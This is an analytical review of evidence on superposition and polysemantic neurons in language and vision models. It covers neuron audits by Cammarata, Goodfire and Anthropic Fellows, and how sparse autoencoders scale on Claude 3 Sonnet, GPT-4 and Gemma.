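The exponents are indirect evidence. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and the team could not separate the error due to width from the error due to depth. They also cite an earlier theory that instead attributes 1/*m* scaling to noise averaging out over many redundant parameters, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

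More importantly, the study measures the output vectors of tokens, not the features in the middle layers, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence is a quotation. Tokens are also an easy case, because only one of them comes next. If exactly one feature is active at a time, a plane has room for any number of features, since the active feature's direction always gives the highest reading. The difficulty in the pentagon came from features that were active together. The Decoder reports that the researchers expect the power law to break down once a model's width matches its vocabulary size. That width would end the crowding of tokens, but a middle layer could still have more features than dimensions.

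### Measurements inside the network

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition among neurons. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. For each feature they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the feature is present. They limited each probe to *k* neurons and lowered *k* from 256 to 1 to see how few were enough to detect the feature.

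Their strongest evidence for superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. In early layers they found many single neurons whose activation distinguished a compound word almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably indicated "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Two-token phrases suit this scheme because only one can end at a given position, so two are never active together there and the worst kind of interference never arises.

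Two further checks supported this reading. First, single neurons predicted the compound words better than random directions in the same layer did, which is evidence against the features merely being rotated away from the neurons. Second, in an idealised model of phrase detection with shared neurons, each neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias to ignore partial matches. The team found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

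In the middle layers, by contrast, the team found neurons that seemed to represent a single feature, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One of these fired on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code. Switching off a French neuron in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its error on other text. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

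Gurnee and colleagues write that conclusive proof of superposition requires identifying more features than neurons. They did not meet that standard, since they probed for about a hundred features and even their smallest model has about 12,000 neurons. They argued instead that it is plausible, because GPT-3 can probably recognise the names of more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and recognising each name takes several tokens. A feature that needs three neurons may also be a combination of three simpler features, as "living female soccer player" combines being alive, being female and being a soccer player. Their work shows that some neurons in early layers take part in many features and that some features need several neurons. This makes superposition likely in those layers, but it doesn't establish how many features there are.

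Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to get a number. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is then

*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, *F* is 1,000, and uneven shares make it smaller. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share neurons. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. In Pythia-70M, the measure peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined, which agrees with the probing results.

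However, rare features, the ones that superposition is supposed to accommodate, have little effect on *F*. If 1,000 latents share 99% of the activation equally and a million others share the remaining 1%, *F* is about 1,130, only slightly more than the 1,000 it would be without the million. *F* measures how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the latents more than how many features the layer contains. When Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist attacks, the number of effective features sometimes went up, mainly when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. This conflicts with what the toy networks suggested, since they became easier to attack as superposition formed.

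Not every network needs superposition. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, Bereska and colleagues found no more effective features than neurons, probably because the inputs were not sparse. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) makes a similar claim about transformers that forecast time series such as weather and electricity use. The model was a one-layer PatchTST, a standard forecasting transformer, with only 32 to 256 neurons. Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders with half as many latents as neurons, the same number, and four times as many, then ran the model on their reconstructions. If the neurons had held many overlapping features, the largest dictionary should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest, but the average difference over eight benchmarks was 0.214%.

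The result is believable for these models, though one argument for it is weak. Yıldırım writes in the abstract that large parts of the bigger dictionaries stayed inactive, but in the detailed results over 90% of latents were active on every benchmark except one about road traffic. The experiment also tested only the MLP activations, not the residual stream. Simple linear models forecast these series about as well as transformers do, so the task probably involves few features. The toy theory predicts no superposition when features don't outnumber dimensions, so the result fits it and has little bearing on language models, as Yıldırım largely accepts.

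### What counts as a feature

In all of these studies, the number of features depends on what counts as a feature. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't serve as the count, because the researcher chooses it. Checking that the latents seem interpretable isn't enough either, because sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks can also produce latents that seem interpretable. If the tool that extracts features also defines them, a count that exceeds the number of dimensions may be a result of the tool rather than the language model.

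One remedy is to define features without reference to any network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) defines a feature as a property whose value depends only on the input text, so someone could list features before examining the model and then test how many of them its activations contain. The paper also distinguishes whether the activations represent a feature linearly from whether a linear readout can recover it, and finds that an exponential number of features is possible in both cases.

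The count still depends on how the features are read out. A ReLU can recover two rare features from opposite ends of a single dimension, as in the toy model, but Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The gap between linear and nonlinear readouts grows in larger spaces. If *k* features are active at once, a single linear map that works for every combination of them needs nearly *k*² dimensions, while the compressed-sensing methods mentioned earlier need only about *k*, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 active features, that means roughly 10,000 dimensions rather than some multiple of 100. Shi and colleagues therefore count features per dimension only after specifying the kind of readout, the distribution of feature values and the error.

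These conventions make it possible to count features, but the count may include some the network doesn't use, because a property can be readable from the activations without affecting the output. A convincing count for a middle layer would need a list of properties, fixed in advance and longer than the layer is wide, and evidence that changing each property changes the model's behavior in the expected way. The vocabulary provides such a list for the output vectors, because the model has to score every token in it. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the features for their probes in advance, but they chose only about a hundred, and a list for one MLP layer of Qwen3-32B would have to be more than 250 times as long.

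## Is superposition the reason single neurons looked unreadable?

Superposition was probably not the main reason single neurons looked unreadable. In 2023 an automated method could explain fewer than one in fifty neurons of GPT-2 XL. In 2026 Cammarata re-examined the same model with better tools and found one main meaning for most of the neurons he sampled. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard he applied. But the newer studies mostly describe what neurons do when they fire strongly, and superposition could still be present in the rest of their activity.

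### The evidence up to 2023

The neuron that fired for both cats and cars is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), and *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their summary: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Its activation alone doesn't show which of these is in the picture.

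That neuron was evidence of polysemanticity, but the evidence for superposition came from a circuit in the same paper, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata said it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw.

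Language models looked even less readable. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project in which one language model wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the team scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, a rater scored neurons from a one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

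Superposition would produce these results, but so would a poor description-writer or an accident of training. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental polysemanticity", in which a network's random starting weights can leave a constant fraction of its neurons polysemantic, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen without a shortage of neurons. If each of 1,000 features lands on one of 1,000 neurons at random, on average about 368 neurons get no feature, 368 get exactly one, and 264 get two or more. With 10,000 neurons for the same 1,000 features, about 5% of the neurons in use still have more than one. Chance alone would make these mixtures arbitrary, as they are under superposition, and two networks trained from different random starts would mix different features.

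### The V shape and the car circuit

In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata describes opening the grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and asking, for a few seconds, what one thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

The V shape also accounts for images you wouldn't expect from a "cat and car" neuron. The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, Hindustan Times adds. These responses are better evidence than the original pair of images, because almost any two things have something in common if you describe them loosely enough.

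Cammarata narrowed the claim in a 30 October revision of the essay, which clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. A pure V detector would respond to any V of the right size and angle, whatever the object. If the neuron prefers cats and cars to equally pointed objects, the V explains why it responds to both but does not fully describe what it detects. This neuron alone is still not enough to determine whether a picture contains a cat.

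His objection to the car circuit is more damaging to the old interpretation. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, a later part of the network should combine those neurons to recover the car, but Cammarata reports that nothing does. He now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalization and composition. *I Can See Everything* quotes a related finding from his essay, that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A neuron that people had labelled "dog" might therefore be responding correctly to a car's pose.

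Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the shape that superposition requires. The closest example in a language model may be the three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added together to identify "social security". By Cammarata's standard, they would also have to show that the model itself uses this sum in a later layer.

### Retraining InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the model size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret.

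This is his strongest evidence. The retrained network had no more neurons than the original and was trained on the same images, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why only the original was hard to read. He concludes that faults in the original architecture made its later layers "overflow", and that weak tools then made them look even worse.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one would have separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated things in single neurons when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have been the least readable.

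Most of the 2022 toy experiments used unrelated features and penalized the network for errors on each one, so the network could only drop a feature or let it overlap with others. A network that classifies photographs can also discard the difference between two similar things. This may be why the toy results overstated how much mixing to expect in vision models.

Two things limit the result. Cammarata himself decided which neurons were easy to interpret, although he has published the network for others to browse. Photographs are also a more favourable case than text, as Olah had argued in 2023.

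Not every image model has readable neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet, another early image-recognition network, were more complete and easier to understand when they were based on principal components instead of neurons. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

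This peer-reviewed result is evidence against treating neurons as the units of analysis, but it doesn't favour superposition. Principal components are orthogonal and can't outnumber the dimensions. If they describe AlexNet well, the problem in that network is closer to a rotation of the axes than to superposition.

### How neurons grow

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization. He first proposed this in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), written with Goh and colleagues, before he had watched neurons develop. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find during training. They began responding to things related to what they already responded to, and did not pick up unrelated things at random.

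Superposition predicts that the things sharing a neuron will be unrelated and rarely occur together, because such things interfere least. Recursive generalization predicts the opposite, that they will be related, at least through a chain of intermediate steps. Incidental polysemanticity predicts no relation either way.

Someone who saw the neuron from his essay fire on "iy" and "do it yourself", but not on "diy", would reasonably call it polysemantic. But recursive generalization is hard to refute from a finished network, because a chain with enough intermediate steps could connect almost any two things. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training would test the explanation properly, because each link should appear after the one it grew from. If "do it yourself" had come before "diy", the explanation would be wrong for that neuron.

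Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron are related in a way the observer can't see. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

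### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. As testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether such methods also work on those companies' models, whose architectures are not public.

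The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron that activates weakly for steam engines and other voyages. A strict auditor could count several meanings in each. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions, until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

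Cammarata advises against taking any single score too seriously, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number. It would be a mistake to read the difference between 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 as progress. *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the 2023 figure counts neurons while the 90% counts poles. The 2023 method also scored written descriptions by their predictions, whereas the audit checks whether a pole has one main job.

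A second audit removes the difference in models. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself, with the help of modern AI tools, and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Most of the jump therefore happened within a single model. Better tools must explain some of it and a looser standard may explain the rest, but a drop in superposition can't explain any of it, because the model is the same.

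Counting poles can also hide the simplest kind of superposition. If a neuron stored two unrelated features in opposite directions, as the toy networks often did, each pole would have one clear meaning and pass the audit. A neuron whose poles are opposites, such as pointed and round shapes, is more naturally described as measuring one property. How much superposition is compatible with the 90% figure therefore depends on how often a neuron's two poles are related.

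Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Its interpretability product, Silico, is described in Developments Today's *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category* as a way for developers to debug the models they have built. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent audits, particularly of a figure that depends so heavily on judgement.

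### Testing neurons by what they do

Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When *g* is strongly positive, the gate is open and the sign of *u* determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

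The researchers first tested how many of these activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 (in natural-logarithm units), that rise would reduce the probability it gives the correct token by about 6% on a typical token.

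This would be surprising if features lay in directions unrelated to the neurons. Each activation would then be a random mixture of many features, and its values would roughly follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% of values carry only about 38% of the total squared activation, so deleting the rest should raise the loss substantially. The small rise in loss is good evidence that training organizes the computation around individual neurons. It doesn't rule out superposition, because a network that used three shared neurons for each feature would also activate few neurons at a time.

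Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This neuron mixes unrelated things if you go by meaning, but not if you go by spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado".

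Their analysis of modes includes random directions as baselines. This comparison is essential because someone who looks at the strongest activations along almost any direction may find a pattern. If random directions had modes as few and as clear as those of neurons, the results would depend more on the person describing the modes than on the network.

The final tests concern the written descriptions, which AI agents produced by experimenting on the neurons:

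- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- Using the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

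Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else. The 95% accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, a judge that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fired, would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. The simulation test is more demanding because it covers individual tokens and measures the effect on the model.

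All of these tests work best on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions that a short description can cover.

Superposition could still be present in the weaker activations, like the secondary features of neurons in the toy networks. The ablation result shows that weak activations contribute little on average, but they could still matter a lot on rare tokens. If deleting them made the loss ten times as high on one token in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.09%, well within the 2.9%.

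### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap did their work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it on 23 November. Their result is more convincing because it comes from outside Goodfire, and because Anthropic had done much to promote sparse autoencoders. They examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to a model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

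One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to look at a neuron's effect on the output. It fires on a question about a password-cracking program and on a question about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention this connection. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, even though it makes the same contribution each time.

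It is less clear that the 1% figure counts against superposition, because superposition predicts that features sharing a neuron will rarely coincide. Suppose a neuron serves five unrelated features, each present on one token in a thousand. When one of them is present, the chance that any of the other four is also present is about 0.4%. The neuron would be polysemantic even though two of its features would almost never be present on the same token.

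The finding does have some force, because a neuron always writes along the same output vector. If that vector were a blend of two unrelated concepts, the neuron would write both whenever it fired, whichever one it had detected. The rarity of double contributions therefore suggests that most output vectors are not blends. But a network with superposition would still work with a blend as long as the unwanted half did no harm, for example by raising the score of a word that had no chance of coming next. A test based on what changes the model's output might miss that half.

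A stricter test would check whether all of a neuron's contributions, across every context in which it fires, are related to one another. The John neuron would pass, while the imaginary neuron with five features would fail.

### How loose is "one meaning"?

Some OpenAI employees called Cammarata's essay historic, while interpretability researchers were mostly more restrained, according to one of the reactions collected in *I Can See Everything*. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

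The objection is fair for at least some of the examples. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. That is one idea, but it takes a whole sentence to express, and longer descriptions can cover more varied things. Cammarata also recommends describing a neuron without using groups of nouns, which pushes the describer toward abstractions such as shapes and moods. When a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests treating them as a single group, because the network handles them similarly.

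He replies to the complaint about standards that it matters little where the line falls. He thinks the important question is why things share a neuron, and that related meanings are much less of a problem than arbitrary ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether superposition caused the mixing. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to read the network, since a neuron with three related meanings is still ambiguous.

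Tigges and colleagues answer the objection better by asking whether a short description predicts a neuron's behavior, rather than whether the neuron has one meaning. A description that is too loose will predict firings that don't happen, but the test will only reveal this if it includes near misses, such as pointed objects that are neither cats nor cars.

Another challenge concerns the number of neurons involved. inneratom-ai repeated the ablation experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without separate experts) and six mixture-of-experts. For each model they found how many neurons per token it had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to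 about 286,000. The four dense families differed a good deal:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. But larger models still needed more neurons, which makes a complete explanation of their behavior longer and means that even a small error rate produces many errors. If Shone and Dunlap's upper figure of 1% applied to the largest Gemma 3 model, nearly 3,000 of the neurons it needs at each token would contribute two unrelated concepts.

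None of this shows that the neurons are polysemantic, despite the post's title, *LLMs are not already clean*. The experiment counts the neurons that matter but doesn't test what any of them represents. A model with more knowledge might use more of it on each token, with a separate neuron for each piece.

Two of the post's other findings are more relevant to Goodfire's evidence. The 92.2% figure leaves out the "shared expert", a block of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is active on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to keep the model within the same loss. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure suggests.

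The other finding is that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from sorting the input beforehand. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when the measurement is limited to the tokens the router sends them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. If an expert sees only tokens of one kind, any neuron in it will seem selective. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the routing depends much less on what the token is, so the criticism may not apply to that model.

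This is an unreviewed forum post, the first from its account. Goodfire's two pieces are not peer-reviewed either. The ablation experiment needs only open models and a simple rule, so other people can check it fairly easily. The 90% figure is harder to check because someone has to decide what each neuron means. inneratom-ai plan to try this next in their own labelling study.

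## Do sparse autoencoders undo superposition better as they grow?

Sparse autoencoders improve slowly as they grow, and in published trends the error levels off well above zero. The best evidence that superposition is an engineering problem is that researchers have trained much larger autoencoders and fixed several faults in the method since 2023. The main evidence against this view is the part of the activations that no autoencoder has yet reconstructed, because a model predicts text noticeably worse without it.

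Readable neurons wouldn't make these methods unnecessary, because the residual stream would still be crowded.

### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* with *d* entries and approximates it using a few of the *n* directions in its dictionary.

1. The encoder computes a strength for each latent, *f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ). The vector *e*ᵢ and the bias *b*ᵢ are learned.
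2. The decoder adds up the latents' directions, *x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where each *v*ᵢ has length one and *c* is a constant vector.
3. Training adjusts all of these to reduce |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

The dictionary must have more entries (*n*) than the activation vector has dimensions (*d*) to give each feature of a layer in superposition its own entry. As in compressed sensing, recovering *n* strengths from *d* numbers is then possible only if most of the strengths are zero.

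The penalty is necessary because a large dictionary can otherwise reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any features. For example, it could copy the neurons by using one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose sparse autoencoders partly because they are a weak method for recovering features. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, and a network doesn't solve it internally. A stronger algorithm might therefore find features that the network can't recover. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should recover roughly what the network can. Sparse autoencoders are also easy to train on very large datasets.

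The sparsity penalty makes feature activations too low, even when the dictionary is correct. Suppose *x* consists of a single feature with strength *s*, and the dictionary contains the correct direction. The loss for an activation *f* is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and any feature weaker than 0.5 gets zero.

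Several later designs address this. Shi and colleagues describe the main ones in their survey:

- **TopK** keeps the *k* highest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, so there is no need for a penalty. A comma gets as many latents as a technical term, however, and a variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero and a reading above it passes through unchanged, so a strength of 3 stays at 3. Training penalizes the number of active latents instead of their total strength. That number changes in jumps, which give training no slope to follow, so it uses an approximate slope.
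- **Gated** autoencoders decide whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and penalize only the first decision. At many places in the tested models, they needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy as the original design. Human raters who didn't know which design they were judging found the latents about equally interpretable.
- **End-to-end** training asks the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. In one comparison, an ordinary dictionary devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of a single direction that varied a lot but barely affected the output. An end-to-end version devoted two.

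### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. A human rater who didn't know which were latents and which were neurons gave the latents much higher interpretability scores than the neurons, whose median score was zero. Descriptions written by a language model also predicted the latents' activity better than the neurons'. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

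Two findings from this work encouraged people to scale it up. Training on more data made the latents "sharper" in Bricken and colleagues' subjective judgement. Some latents stopped firing during training, but the team could make them fire again by resetting them to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. The team also looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality, but did not find a satisfactory one.

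*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method worked beyond tiny models by training three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, which is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

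| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Latents still in use (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones. The team called a latent dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the dead latents may have been rare rather than broken. Olah guessed that his own name occurs once in 100 million tokens, and a latent for something that rare would be called dead about 90% of the time.

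The way the team planned these runs supports the engineering view, because companies plan language model training the same way and the method needs no new idea about what a feature is. The compute used in training is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The team trained many small dictionaries and found that the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and that the best number of latents grew slightly faster than the best number of steps. They then extrapolated these trends to choose settings for the large runs.

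But the loss that followed this trend was the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty. Templeton and colleagues call this loss a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behavior. They examined four simple features closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about a thousand activations of each fitted a description. Strong activations fitted well. Weaker activations of the bridge feature also included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The team chose these features because they were easy to describe, so we can't judge the typical latent from these ratings. The audits of neurons were hard to judge because they showed the same pattern of clear strong activations and broader weak ones.

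### GPT-4 and the work of scaling

Dead latents turned out to be largely fixable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their large dictionaries died. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder vector as a copy of its decoder direction and added a training term that made dead latents predict whatever the live ones had failed to reconstruct. Only 7% of the 16 million latents were then dead. Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet came from a different model and method, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough guide to progress.

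Other parts of the work involved moving data. Besides shuffling the activations, Anthropic had to show people how each feature behaved on the text around its strongest examples. Those examples were scattered randomly through the dataset, so a job that handled one group of features had to read a lot of data it didn't need. The team added an earlier step that reads the dataset in order and copies the activations each group needs into a separate file. The job for each group then reads only that file.

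Training and evaluating dictionaries takes a lot of computing power, but not a prohibitive amount. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Shi and colleagues report that training the collection took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Evaluation can take more computing than training. In a 2026 audit of evaluation methods, training the dictionaries took about 84 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while evaluating them took at least 500.

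Dictionaries do not seem to have grown much since 2024. In a 2026 discussion of dictionary scale, the largest examples Shi and colleagues gave were still those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A large Anthropic project from 2025 used 10 million latents in total across all 18 layers of a model to imitate what the model's MLP layers compute.

Part of the reason may be that enlarging a dictionary makes some things worse. *SAEBench* compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design. In almost every design, it also made latents more likely to fail to fire on inputs where they should have, because a more specific latent fired instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" if "short" has its own latent. Only the Matryoshka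 design, which makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations by itself, avoided this.

Larger dictionaries can also be better in ways the usual measures don't detect. In models trained on board games, where researchers know the state of the board, dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered that state better than dictionaries with 4,096. Measures that didn't use the board state did not distinguish the two sizes.

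### Does the error fall toward zero?

Reconstruction error matters most to people who want a complete list of features, because anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the list. The interpretability researcher Marks suspects that many people, perhaps most, were excited about sparse autoencoders as a step toward "enumerative safety", the plan to check a model by checking all its features.

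For dictionaries trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error with the formula

*L* = 0.09 + 0.056 *C*^(−0.084)

where *C* is the computing power spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of what went into training GPT-4. The error *L* is scaled so that always guessing the average activation would score 1. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, the formula gives an error of 0.24. If the trend continued, spending as much on the dictionary as OpenAI had spent on GPT-4 would reduce the error only to about 0.15. The second term takes roughly 3,800 times as much compute to halve, and the first never shrinks.

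Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, according to Shi and colleagues. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317)

This is about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It would still be 19% for a billion latents, far more than the researchers tested.

Both formulas are smooth and predictable, which in one sense is what an engineer would want, but they predict that the current method's error will level off at a constant above zero. That constant comes from extrapolating beyond the tested sizes, so the formulas don't prove that this limit exists. A better training method could also lower the constant or remove it. The constant doesn't follow from superposition itself, because the known mathematical limits on interference apply to linear readouts, and a sparse autoencoder's encoder is not linear.

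One possible explanation is that part of the activations isn't sparse. No small set of directions can rebuild a dense mixture of many small components, however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries on GPT-2 small's activations and on random Gaussian data, which has no structure, with the same number of dimensions. Leaving aside any constant part of the error, each doubling of the dictionary cut the error by about 16% on the activations but only about 3% on the random data. If activations contain some of this kind of noise, the error would fall quickly at first and then almost stop falling.

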